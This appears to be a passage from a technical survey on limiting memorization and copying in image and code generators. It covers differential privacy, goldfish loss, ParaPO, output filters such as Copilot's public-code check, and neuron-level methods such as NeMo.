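The face experiments suggest stopping training after the images become good and before copying starts. Stopping then sacrificed little image quality, because FID had stopped improving. The error on training faces started to fall below the error on unseen faces some time before copies appeared, so developers can compare the errors on training and held-out images to judge when to stop.

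On CIFAR-10, stopping training early enough to hide which images were in the training set would have reduced image quality more. In the networks from the group that extracted the Lotz photograph, membership inference became more accurate as image quality improved. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the test identified about 7 percent of training images in the networks with the worst image quality and nearly all of them in those with the best. The researchers had already stopped training at the best FID, and they still extracted the 1,280 CIFAR-10 images mentioned earlier from these models. A developer who wants only to prevent copies can train for much longer than one who wants to prevent membership inference.

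Early stopping also does little to prevent a network from reproducing heavily repeated images. If the 300-step rule extends to duplicates, the network would start reproducing any image with more than about 100 copies in a set of 32,768 before it could draw good faces. The developer would therefore have to remove the duplicates before training.

Using fewer passes is most practical in fine-tuning, where people often train on a few hundred or a few thousand images many times. Mixing in other images lowers each original image's share of the training, but it also takes more computing time and may weaken the style or subject the person wanted the model to learn. A low-rank LoRA trains relatively few parameters, so it avoids much of the copying but may also fit the new images less closely.

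Developers can also use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, to limit how closely a network fits its data. Gu and colleagues tested this with 2,000 training images. Copies made up 61 percent of outputs without weight decay, 36 percent at a setting of 0.01 and 0.03 percent at 0.05. Settings of 0.001 or less made little difference. Strong weight decay restricts everything the network learns, including general patterns. The diffusion models that Gu and colleagues started from used no weight decay.

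A model is more likely to retain what it trains on last, whether that is good programming practice or a company's commission table. Developers can put sensitive material early in training without using extra computing, but they often save their best data for the later stages. OLMo 3's late training stage, for example, included code that its developers had selected for quality.

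## Trials of training methods that limit what one example can teach

Differentially private training limits how far any single example can move a network's weights, with a mathematical guarantee. It differs from weight decay and early stopping, which limit how closely the network fits its training data as a whole.

### How private training works

An ordinary training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how to change the weights to reduce the error. An unusual image can have a very long gradient and dominate the step. Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling*, set out the standard private version:

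1. Include each training example in the batch at random, with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σ · C to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Clipping means that one example can contribute at most C, and the noise helps hide whether it contributed at all. A program called a privacy accountant calculates how much all the steps together could reveal. Developers usually set that total in advance and let the accountant work out how much noise they need. The total is the privacy budget, ε, and a smaller ε means stronger protection:

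chance of an outcome with the example ≤ e^ε · (chance without it) + δ

The outcome can be anything that depends on the trained model, such as someone extracting a photograph. The small number δ allows for rare failures.

The guarantee covers one training example. If a photograph occurs ten times, protecting it means hiding ten examples, and its effective ε is ten times larger. Suppose that an attempt to extract a photograph would succeed one time in a billion on a model that had not trained on it. Leaving δ aside, the guarantee limits the chance after training to these values:

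| ε | Photograph occurs once | Photograph occurs ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a billion | 2.7 in a billion |
| 1 | 2.7 in a billion | 1 in 45,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 45,000 | No limit |

Most of the images that researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Even differentially private training with ε = 1 would not usefully limit what a model could learn from that many copies, so developers need to deduplicate the data before they train privately.

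The limit holds no matter how cleverly or how often someone prompts the model, but it doesn't cover anything the model learned before private training began. The model can also still learn whatever many examples share, which could include the carpet seller's furnished room as well as the general look of a face.

### Private image generation

In 2023 the researchers who extracted the Lotz photograph tried private training on their CIFAR-10 diffusion models. Training consistently diverged (broke down instead of settling on a working model), even at ε of 50 or more, where the guarantee is practically meaningless. Either substantial clipping or substantial noise alone was enough to make training fail.

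Large networks are hard to train this way because every weight receives noise. The total length of the noise is about σ · C · √(number of weights), where C is the most that one example can contribute. With σ = 1 and 4 million weights, the noise is about 2,000 times C. Larger batches help because the examples' contributions add up while the noise stays the same. Training fewer weights also helps. *DP-LDMs* (2023) responded to the CIFAR-10 failure by starting from a pretrained model and privately training only its attention modules and the parts that process captions or labels.

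Private training from scratch now works on CIFAR-10, but the generated pictures are poor. In *From Easy to Hard++*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small diffusion network with 3.8 million weights, starting with easier material. The network trained first on noisy averages of many images, then on pictures that a helper network had generated to match a noisy summary of the collection's textures. It then trained privately on the real images.

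| Training on CIFAR-10 | FID at ε = 10 | FID at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private diffusion without the easier stages | 110.1 | 206.4 |
| Gong and colleagues' method | 69.0 | 120.4 |

Ordinary diffusion models score between 3 and 4 on the same images. The method did better on celebrity faces, where its FID was 20.0 at ε = 10 and 7.0 when the researchers turned the noise off.

Pretraining on public images makes a large difference. Bayrooti and colleagues found that private fine-tuning on captioned celebrity faces lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's FID from 64.7 to 25.9 at ε = 1, almost the same as fine-tuning without privacy (25.7). Their method privately trains on only a coarse version of each face and uses a public model to add the detail. Its FID was 18.2 without privacy, 22.2 at ε = 10 and 39.4 at ε = 1.

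The guarantee in these experiments covers the new faces but not their captions, which the researchers treated as public. It also doesn't cover the images Stable Diffusion had already trained on, so a privately fine-tuned version could still reproduce the Lotz portrait.

Developers can also get better pictures by protecting less of each image. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) treats blurred versions of three million bedroom photographs as public and protects only the remaining detail. At ε = 0.5, this gave an FID of 42.4, compared with 26.5 without privacy protection, while protecting the whole image led to severe colour distortion. The guarantee does little for anyone whose room is recognizable in the blurred version.

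A method with a better FID can also produce less useful images. In a test on handwritten digits, *StraightDP* (2026) compared two private methods with FIDs of 62.7 and 66.7. The method with the slightly better FID, 62.7, was 3.5 times worse on a measure of how useful its labelled images were, because FID is barely affected by whether a picture shows the digit the user asked for.

The evidence on copying itself is thinner and mixed. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with differential privacy at ε of 1, 4 and 10. The outputs lost details of the training images, such as particular pillows, and four membership inference attacks stopped working. But *Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that clipping gradients and adding noise lowered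 image quality without solving the copying problem. The amount of noise might explain the disagreement, since a little noise can spoil fine detail without giving a small ε.

Even a small ε doesn't rule out membership inference. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) still detected some training images of digits at ε = 1. This is consistent with the differential privacy guarantee, which at that setting allows one training example to raise the chance of an outcome by a factor of 2.7.

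### Private fine-tuning of code models

Catal and colleagues ran the main test on code, using the six models and 25 Python projects mentioned earlier. The models were two sizes each of CodeLlama, CodeGen and DeepSeek-Coder, with between 1.3 and 13 billion weights. The projects contained 1,346 files after deduplication. They fine-tuned each model for six passes over the data, once without differential privacy and once at each of three privacy levels (ε of 0.1, 1 and 10), which gave 24 fine-tuned models.

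They then ran the usual 50-token completion test on 3,000 passages from the training files, but sampled five continuations for each prompt. A continuation counted as a copy if it matched exactly or scored above 0.85 on CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares the structure of the code and how values move through it.

Private training sharply reduced copying on average. With six pairs of models, the researchers' statistical test can give a significant result only if all six change in the same direction. The reductions at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 were significant, so every model copied less at those settings. The three private settings didn't differ significantly from each other.

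The reduction at ε = 10 varied a lot by type of passage:

| Type of passage | Fall in copying at ε = 10 |
|---|---|
| Import statements | About 100% |
| Licences | About 70% |
| Control flow, such as loops and "if" statements | About 20% |

Licences remained the most copied type. The 70 percent figure comes from only about 20 passages, but it is consistent with the guarantee being weaker for repeated items. Most of the copied control flow matched only approximately. Some of those matches may have been ordinary, predictable code, which private training wouldn't remove.

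At ε = 10, the guarantee would allow copying to become 22,000 times more likely, so the measured reduction is much better than the guarantee requires. The reduction probably comes from the clipping and noise making it harder for the model to fit individual passages. A more thorough extraction attempt might recover more.

The guarantee was also weaker than it looks from the values of ε, because Catal and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training samples, while developers usually aim for a much smaller value. A program that published one training sample at random would expose each sample with a probability about equal to their δ. They also appear to have cut the files into overlapping samples. If so, a passage in an overlap counts as more than one example.

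Private training had no significant effect on how often the models wrote working code, either on the 164 HumanEval problems or on 45 problems taken from the training projects. With only six models tested, this result shows only that they did not all get worse. The models did become worse at predicting code from held-out files at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1. Training time and energy use rose, but not significantly.

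These results apply to fine-tuning with small adapters. Catal and colleagues used rank-4 LoRA, which can change a model much less than full training can. Most of a model's programming ability comes from its original training, so it could keep its HumanEval score even if private fine-tuning taught it very little about the new projects. The experiment doesn't show whether developers could train a code model privately from scratch, and private fine-tuning doesn't protect the code that the six models had already trained on.

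### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The goldfish loss is a simpler method that adds no noise and gives no comparable guarantee. Hans and colleagues introduced it for language models in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024). The model still reads every token of a passage, but the training program ignores its prediction error on about one token in k. To reproduce the passage later, the model has to guess each of those tokens, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original. If it guesses each one correctly with probability g, its chance of copying n tokens is roughly:

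chance of a full copy ≈ g^(n/k)

A 50-token passage has about 12 gaps when k = 4. If the model predicts each missing token correctly half the time, it will copy the passage about once in 4,000 tries. If the passage is predictable enough to raise that accuracy to 95 percent, the model will copy it more than half the time. The method should therefore protect arbitrary constants in code better than routine loops, though copying routine loops also matters less.

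The gaps have to fall in the same places whenever a passage recurs, or the model would eventually learn every token. The program therefore decides whether to skip a token by applying a fixed formula to the preceding tokens (13 in the main version). An exact copy gets the same gaps, but renaming a variable changes the decisions for the next 13 tokens. A model trained on many near-duplicates of a function could therefore fill the gaps in one version from another.

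In their hardest test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. This setting leaves a quarter of the tokens out of the training loss, so the model needs about a third more text to make up the difference. Membership inference still worked to some extent, because the model had learned the other three-quarters of each passage.

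Apertus, a family of open language models with up to 70 billion weights, used a version of this loss throughout pretraining in 2025. Its developers reported that the loss strongly suppressed verbatim recall without harming performance on standard tests.

### Training a finished model to paraphrase

Developers can also try to reduce copying after a model has memorized its data. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) did this in *ParaPO* with language models of 7 and 8 billion weights. They prompted each model with the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely. A larger model then paraphrased each passage, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model to prefer the paraphrase.

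The fine-tuning compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the process began:

gain = log(paraphrase's probability now ÷ before) − log(original's probability now ÷ before)

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 · gain)))

At the start, the gain is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the original passage becomes 22,000 times less likely while the paraphrase stays the same, the gain is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

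The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The figures for web and book passages are the percentage of continuations that largely matched the source. The figures for creative writing are the percentage of 11-token runs in the output that also occurred in a large collection of web text, books and code.

| Model | Web | Books | Creative writing | Famous texts recalled on request | Maths problems solved |
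|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 | 58.0 |
| After ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 53.5 |
| After ParaPO on random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 54.5 |

Copying fell even on books, although the fine-tuning passages came from web pages. The model had therefore learned to avoid memorized wording in general, not just those 16,000 passages. Fine-tuning on random passages reduced copying from books much less. The main drawback was that the model almost lost the ability to recite famous public-domain books and poems when a user asked for them.

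Another version of the training added a switch to keep that ability. Half of the training pairs came with the instruction "Copying: No" and rewarded the paraphrase, while the other half came with "Copying: Yes" and rewarded the original text. The training also included ordinary preference data and started from Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama already trained to follow instructions. With copying off, the score on web passages fell from 19.9 to 7.6. With copying on, recall of famous texts was 27.5, almost the same as the original 28.0. But the model also followed instructions less well with copying off, and its score on one standard test fell from 32.8 to 23.9.

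ParaPO reduces regurgitation, but anyone who controls the instruction can turn copying back on, which shows that the memorized text is still in the weights. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether further fine-tuning would undo ParaPO's effect.

These trials also didn't test code models. Paraphrased code can still be a functional copy, like the Bulgarian commission table, so a model that learned to prefer different wording might keep the same rates and thresholds. The closest equivalent in fiction is reusing a source's characters and plot events, and ParaPO had little effect on that. The share of stories that reused several characters from a source rose from 5.9 to 6.4 percent, and the share that reused many plot events fell from 2.0 to 1.2 percent.

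### Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee about a model's outputs instead of its weights. They call a model near access-free if, for every copyrighted work and every prompt, it satisfies this limit:

chance of an output ≤ 2^k · (chance from a model trained without the work)

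If k is small and the comparison model would almost never produce the work by accident, the protected model will almost never produce it either. The weights could still contain the entire training set, which differential privacy would rule out.

Training a comparison model for every work would be impractical, so the simplest method trains only two models. The developer splits the data so that each work occurs in only one half and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, the combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose each model returns a different memorized picture half the time and otherwise samples from the same range of new pictures. The other model gives each memorized picture a probability of zero, so the combined model produces only new pictures.

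For images, Vyas and colleagues tested a variant that generates a picture with a model trained on all the data. It rejects the picture if either of two other models, each trained on half the data, assigns it a far lower probability than the full model does. They added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, with all the copies of one picture in one half and all the copies of the other in the other half. The full model reproduced both pictures. With the rejection step, none of 2,000 outputs was a copy, and the step rejected only 3.5 percent of the full model's pictures.

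The value of k in this test was about 500, which allows the model to be up to 2^500 times more likely to produce a picture than a model that never saw it. The researchers estimate that a model that never saw a given CIFAR-10 picture would produce it exactly with a probability of about 2^−7680. The upper limit on the probability of an exact copy is therefore still tiny, at about 2^−7180, but the test gives much less assurance about close copies.

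Repetition is again the practical problem, because if copies of a photograph end up in both halves, both models can memorize it and comparing them won't detect the memorization. Vyas and colleagues solve this by splitting the data into one more part than there are copies, so a photograph that occurs 100 times could require 101 models.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proved that a model can meet the definition and still copy. One problem is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. If each answer reveals a small part of the training data, a user can ask enough questions to reconstruct all of it.

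A single prompt can also defeat the method that takes the lower of the two models' probabilities. Suppose a prompt describes only the ideas in one training picture. The model trained on that picture always returns it, while the other model returns it one time in a billion. The first model gives every other picture a probability of zero, so the lower probability is one in a billion for the memorized picture and zero for everything else. Scaling these to add up to 1 makes the copy certain. The theorem still holds, because k for this prompt is about 30, but it does not protect the picture. Cohen built this example to prove a point, but a caption that belongs to only one photograph could create much the same situation.

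Such definitions also face legal objections. Cohen cites Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that someone who copies a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that the definitions are too strict about uses the law permits, such as fair use, and too lenient when many training items contain parts of the same work.

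Cohen proposes a different guarantee, which covers users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never trained on it. He proves that differentially private training provides this protection if no more than one training item derives from any copyrighted work. With N such works in the data, the limit is:

chance of copying ≤ (e^ε · N + 1) · (user's chance with a clean model) + N · δ

For 10,000 works, ε = 1 and a user with a one-in-a-billion chance, the first term is about one in 37,000. The second term is small only if δ is far below one in 10,000. At δ = 1/N, it equals 1 and there is no guarantee.

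Preparing the data is harder than ordinary deduplication, because a parody and the original count as two items from the same work even if they look quite different. Cohen thinks developers could, at considerable expense, prepare tens of thousands of items this way, which might be enough for fine-tuning. He considers it hopeless for the data needed to pretrain a large model.

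## Trials of output filters and changes at generation time

Developers can also leave a trained model as it is and either check its output before showing it to the user or change how the model generates it. GitHub added a check to Copilot in June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the check could block suggestions of 150 characters or more that matched public code, ignoring spacing.

### Copilot's check against public code

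According to its current documentation, GitHub compares each suggestion and the code around it with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The comparison covers about 150 characters, or roughly four lines of code.

Copilot users choose whether to block or allow matches, unless their employer has chosen for them. If they block matches, Copilot withholds any suggestion with a match "or a near match", as GitHub puts it. If they allow matches, Copilot shows the suggestion and gives links to the matching files, along with the name of any licence it found. In a code editor, Copilot logs these details once the programmer accepts the suggestion. In a chat, the answer comes with a notice that links to them. Copilot doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered.

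A match doesn't prove that the model copied anything. To test the feature, GitHub tells programmers to type the opening line of FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise, because the usual solution matches public files. In a sample log for this exercise, one matching file is under the GNU General Public License and another has no licence that GitHub could identify. But someone who had never seen either file could easily write the same lines.

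GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1 percent of suggestions. Its 2021 study found a much lower rate of one in 11,000, but that study required longer matches and excluded common code by hand.

The index also differs from the model's training data. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it can lack recent code and code deleted before the last refresh. It also leaves out private repositories and other websites. If the laboratory had published its sensor function only on its own site, Copilot could reproduce the function word for word without the filter finding a match. Reworded code such as the Bulgarian commission table would probably pass too.

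GitHub's list of policies shows that two Copilot products can't block matching code. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the coding agent, which carries out programming tasks on its own, keeps matching code even when the user has chosen to block it, and only highlights the match in its session log. An agent can write hundreds of lines before anyone reviews them, so a programmer is probably more likely to miss a match in the agent's code than in an editor that suggests a few lines at a time.

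### Filters that forbid exact copies

GitHub has not published exactly how its filter works. To study such filters, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built their own for language models. It works as the model writes:

1. The model proposes a next token.
2. The program checks whether this token and the nine before it form a run that occurs in the training data.
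3. If they do, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

Searching the training data at every token would be too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a run of tokens, the program calculates several positions from it and sets the bits there to 1. It later treats a run as stored if all its bits are 1. This never misses a stored run, but it may falsely match a new run whose bits were all set by other runs. If half the bits are 1 and each run has seven positions, about one new run in 128 will be a false match.

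A filter storing every ten-token run in an 800-gigabyte text collection took up 40.5 gigabytes. Storing only repeated runs reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes, but the smaller filter can't stop a model from copying a passage that occurred only once.

The filter blocked exact copies of the stored runs but let near-copies through. When the filter blocks a token, the model often picks a close substitute, such as another spelling, and then returns to the original text. One change in every ten tokens is enough to pass, so a 50-token passage can keep 45 of its tokens. Many of the near-copies that Ippolito and colleagues examined were lists of numbers. In code, a forced change could also cause errors. If it altered one of the sensor function's calibration constants, the function would still be mostly a copy but would give wrong readings.

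Ippolito and colleagues also found that Copilot's filter let through memorized code that differed slightly from the original in wording or layout, sometimes when nobody was trying to get around the filter. They tested the 2022 version, so their results don't show how many near-copies pass today.

### Matching images against the training set

An image service could compare the SSCD embedding of each generated picture with those of the training images, and withhold any picture that is too similar to one of them. If each embedding has 512 numbers of two bytes each, an index of Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images would take up about 164 gigabytes. The service can check a picture only after generating it. To build the index, it also needs the training images, which most people who run a released model don't have.

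False matches are a problem because the index is so large. Suppose the similarity measure matches two unrelated pictures only once in 10 billion comparisons. A search compares each new picture with 160 million others, so it would wrongly flag about 1.6 percent of new pictures. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors but miss more cropped and partial copies.

Chen and colleagues, who also developed the method of adding detected objects to captions, tried to improve the measure by combining three embeddings, which represent small patches of the image, its overall content and its texture. They tested the combination on 1,200 pairs of images, but only about 25 were exact or nearly exact copies, so a single mistake would change the detection rate for these copies by about four percentage points. For the pairs without copying, they picked a random training image of the same kind. This made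 the test easier than a real search, which compares each picture with the most similar of millions of training images.

### Detecting memorized prompts

A service can also try to stop a copy before the picture is finished. Midjourney once banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid reproducing a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* notes that the model could still recreate it. The ban also blocked harmless requests.

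That paper, by Wen and colleagues, instead uses the gap between the denoiser's estimates with and without the prompt, which is usually larger for memorized prompts:

signal = average over the steps of ‖estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt‖

Guidance already requires both estimates, so measuring the gap takes almost no extra computation. The researchers tested the signal on the 500 standard prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and on 2,000 other prompts that they assumed were not memorized. They compared it with Carlini and colleagues' method, which looks for prompts that repeatedly produce the same picture. The table shows how many memorized prompts each test found when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other prompts.

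| Test | Images per prompt | Memorized prompts found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the first step | 1 | 76% | 0.2 seconds |
| Gap at the first step | 4 | 91% | 0.8 seconds |
| Average gap over ten steps | 1 | 94% | 1.9 seconds |
| Similarity between finished images | 16 | 52% | 40 seconds |

These detection rates may be too high. Webster found the 500 prompts using a similar first-step signal, so the test may leave out memorized prompts that have a weaker effect early on. The gap was also somewhat smaller for template copies than for exact copies.

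False alarms would also be common in ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 is memorized, the fastest test would flag 76 memorized prompts and 999 others out of 100,000. Refusing every flagged prompt would mostly turn away harmless requests, so changing how the model generates the picture makes more sense.

Wen and colleagues do this by adjusting the prompt's vectors until the gap at the first step falls to a chosen target. This takes up to six seconds. A lower target reduces copying more but moves the vectors further from what the user asked for. The same calculation shows which words contribute most to the gap, so a service could suggest the user change them.

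### Delaying guidance

*Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the timing of guidance can determine whether the model copies a training image. In one example with 50 denoising steps, the model still produced the memorized picture when guidance started about a quarter of the way through, but it produced a new picture when guidance started one step later.

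The method sets the guidance strength w to 0 at first, so the picture develops as it would without a prompt. The program tracks the gap between the estimates made with and without the prompt, and turns guidance on once the gap stops falling and starts to rise. In some fine-tuned models the gap drops at the same step for every prompt, so a fixed delay works. A variant called opposite guidance starts with a negative w, which pushes the picture away from the prompted estimate and usually makes the gap fall sooner. If guidance starts too late, the picture no longer matches the prompt.

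Jain and colleagues compared delayed guidance with Wen and colleagues' method and with Ren and colleagues' method, which reduces attention to the words that trigger copying. The table gives the SSCD score that the most copy-like 5 percent of outputs exceeded.

| Model and prompts | No change | Delayed guidance | Adjusted prompt vectors | Reduced attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on 10,000 web images | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
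| Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned with 200 images repeated 200 times | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, standard 500 prompts | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Delayed guidance worked best on the two fine-tuned models, while reducing attention worked best on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. An operator who doesn't know why a model copies training images would therefore have trouble choosing between the two methods.

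The last row also shows that average scores can mislead. On the standard prompts, delayed guidance lowered the average SSCD score from 0.55 to 0.30, well below the usual threshold for a copy, but one output in 20 still scored above 0.87, which is close to an exact copy. In this test, reducing attention also kept the pictures closer to their prompts than delayed guidance did, with a CLIP score of 0.311 compared with 0.290. The unchanged model scored 0.314.

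Delayed guidance took 1.26 seconds per image, the same as ordinary generation, compared with 2.86 seconds for Wen and colleagues' method and 2.08 for Ren and colleagues'. But the service first has to detect that a prompt is memorized, because ordinary prompts don't show the same drop in the gap.

### Spreading attention and strengthening words

Many of these adjustments weaken the prompt's effect, which can make the picture match it less closely. Joo and colleagues tried to reduce copying while making the prompt's words count for more. They change the model's cross-attention weights in two ways:

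1. During the first 5 of 50 steps, the program blurs the weights along the prompt, so that each token passes some of its weight to nearby tokens. A setting called σ controls how far the weight spreads.
2. At every step, the program doubles the weights of the prompt's words and cuts those of the padding to a tenth. The first end-of-text marker gets neither change.

If one word in the middle of a long prompt has all the attention, blurring with σ = 1 leaves 40 percent of the weight on that word, and doubling every weight then raises this to 80 percent. The prompt's total weight has doubled, but the word has less than it did before blurring. With σ = 4, it has 20 percent after doubling. If a single name triggers the copy, its effect should weaken while the words around it become more important.

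This works only if neighbouring words share some of the information the picture needs. Joo and colleagues prove that strengthening can preserve the shared information and still weaken the original word if:

1 / (1 − v) ≤ strengthening factor < 1 / r

Here r is the share of weight that stays on the original word after blurring, and v measures how much the shared information varies between neighbouring words. With σ = 1, r is 0.40, so the factor must be below 2.5. Doubling satisfies both conditions if v is at most 0.5. The proof covers a single attention calculation, so it can't show what happens to the finished picture.

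The researchers therefore generated ten images for each of the 500 standard prompts. One of the methods they compared theirs with searches for starting noise that makes the model respond less strongly to the prompt. At one setting of each, the two methods had the same average SSCD score:

| Method | SSCD score | Prompt match (CLIP) | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5439 | 0.3012 | −0.01 |
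| Spreading and strengthening, σ = 4 | 0.2265 | 0.2731 | −0.24 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 0.2265 | 0.2647 | −0.35 |

Comparing the two methods at equal similarity to training images is useful because a method can usually improve its prompt match by allowing more copying. Both methods reduced how closely the pictures matched their prompts, but the reduction was about a quarter smaller with Joo and colleagues' method. Their method also scored better on ImageReward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

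Most of the reduction in copying came from changing the weights of the words and padding, not from the blur that spreads attention. In a test on 340 of the prompts, changing the weights alone lowered the SSCD score from 0.547 to 0.205. Adding the blur raised the score slightly, to 0.209, but improved the prompt match from 0.260 to 0.269. Much of the reduction may come from weakening the padding, which would fit Kim and No's finding that changing the padding can prevent exact copies.

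Joo and colleagues also tested whether their changes work simply by weakening guidance. Changing only the direction of the guidance lowered the SSCD score from 0.547 to 0.343, while changing only its strength lowered it to 0.499.

The pictures still follow the prompt somewhat less closely. In a separate run, raising σ from 1 to 100 lowered the SSCD score from 0.233 to 0.145, but it also lowered the prompt match from 0.272 to 0.243. The prompt match was 0.299 without any change.

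A service could limit this loss by changing only the prompts that a detector flags. Joo and colleagues tried this with Wen and colleagues' first-step test, set to wrongly flag 5 percent of ordinary prompts. The average preference score for ordinary prompts barely changed. For memorized prompts, the SSCD score fell from 0.549 to 0.348, compared with 0.208 when they applied their method to every prompt. Selective use therefore achieved only about 59 percent of the reduction from treating every prompt, probably because the detector missed many memorized prompts.

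### Correcting a picture during generation

Many methods restart generation once they detect a memorized prompt. In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct the picture without restarting. They noticed that memorized prompts make the picture change by unusual amounts from one denoising step to the next. Guidance can push such a picture too far at each step. With Stable Diffusion 1's default sampling method, this can leave visible damage in the finished copy.

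Their program first learns what is normal from a small set of ordinary generations, such as 50:

normal range at each step = average size of the change ± 3 standard deviations

If a new picture leaves the normal range, the program pulls it back into that range. For mild cases, it limits the overall size of the picture's numbers during the early steps. For strong cases, it also limits the size of each change and continues through the last step. Huang and colleagues found no remaining copies in their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the method added about 0.01 seconds per image.

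Other researchers change only a small part of the network's calculation. Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which calculate separate sets of attention weights. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared each head's weights with and without the prompt. For memorized prompts, the weights of a few heads in the first four layers changed much more than the rest. Weakening the three heads with the largest change in a layer reduced copying substantially, while weakening the three with the smallest had almost no effect. Weakening three random heads had a moderate effect, perhaps because they sometimes included heads with large changes.

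Switching off a whole head can damage the picture, so the final method removes only part of its output:

new output = prompted output − λ · (part of it that points along the difference between prompted and unprompted outputs)

The setting λ controls how much the program removes. Lian and colleagues report a better balance between copying and image quality than earlier methods. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, including a version of 1.4 they fine-tuned on 2,500 captioned images.

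*Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) also uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 to compare its method with those of Wen and colleagues and of Ren and colleagues. A method that removes every known copy from this model can still miss other memorized images or work less well on newer models.

### Who can rely on these measures

A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply a filter to every request. If someone reports a copied photograph, the company can add it to the filter without retraining the model. Users can still look for prompts that get around the filter, but they can't switch it off unless the company lets them, as GitHub does with Copilot's check.

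Output filters and changes to guidance and attention do not protect published weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these measures and generate the memorized pictures again. *You Don't Need All That Attention* proposes a method with this limit. The method leaves memorized content in the weights and, during generation, steers the picture away from the memorized image and towards a safer target.

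These measures can still help people who run a downloaded model and want to avoid accidental copies, especially if their software turns them on by default. But to stop every user from recovering a particular photograph, the developer would have to remove it from the weights before publishing them.

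## Experiments that locate stored items and try to remove them

If a model stored each memorized photograph in its own small group of weights, a developer could delete that group before publishing the model without affecting the rest. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for such groups in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that switching off a handful of neurons often stopped the model from reproducing a memorized image.

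### Neurons that start a copy

NeMo searches the cross-attention layers, the only parts of the denoiser that process the text vectors directly. These layers compute attention weights and values, and the values determine what each text vector contributes to the picture. Each number in the values comes from one neuron, and switching off the neuron sets that number to zero.

NeMo needs a quick check for whether a prompt still leads to a copy. A memorized prompt changes the picture in much the same way whatever the starting noise, so the program runs one denoising step from several starting noises and measures how similar the changes are. It compares the result with a limit based on 50,000 ordinary prompts. The search then has two stages:

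1. The program switches off neurons that respond unusually strongly to the memorized prompt, starting with those more than five standard deviations from their normal activity. It lowers this bar until the check no longer indicates a copy.
2. The program switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then individually. Only neurons whose return would restore the copy stay off.

Hintersdorf and colleagues ran NeMo on the 500 standard prompts. For prompts that return exact copies, the method switched off a median of four neurons, compared with 26.5 after the first stage alone. In 28 cases a single neuron was enough. The typical SSCD score between the output and the training image fell from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Ordinary pictures looked about as good as before, even with 750 neurons switched off.

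Template copies were less concentrated. The median was 21 neurons, and about a third of these prompts needed 50 or more.

The neurons are too small to contain the photographs. Each has 768 weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which would hold about 2,800 bits at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues estimated for language models. That is less than 2 percent of a small compressed photograph. Many images also depend on the same neurons. Two of them, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17 percent of the exact-copy prompts. Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that these neurons trigger the copying, which other parts of the network then carry out.

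### Images that return after pruning

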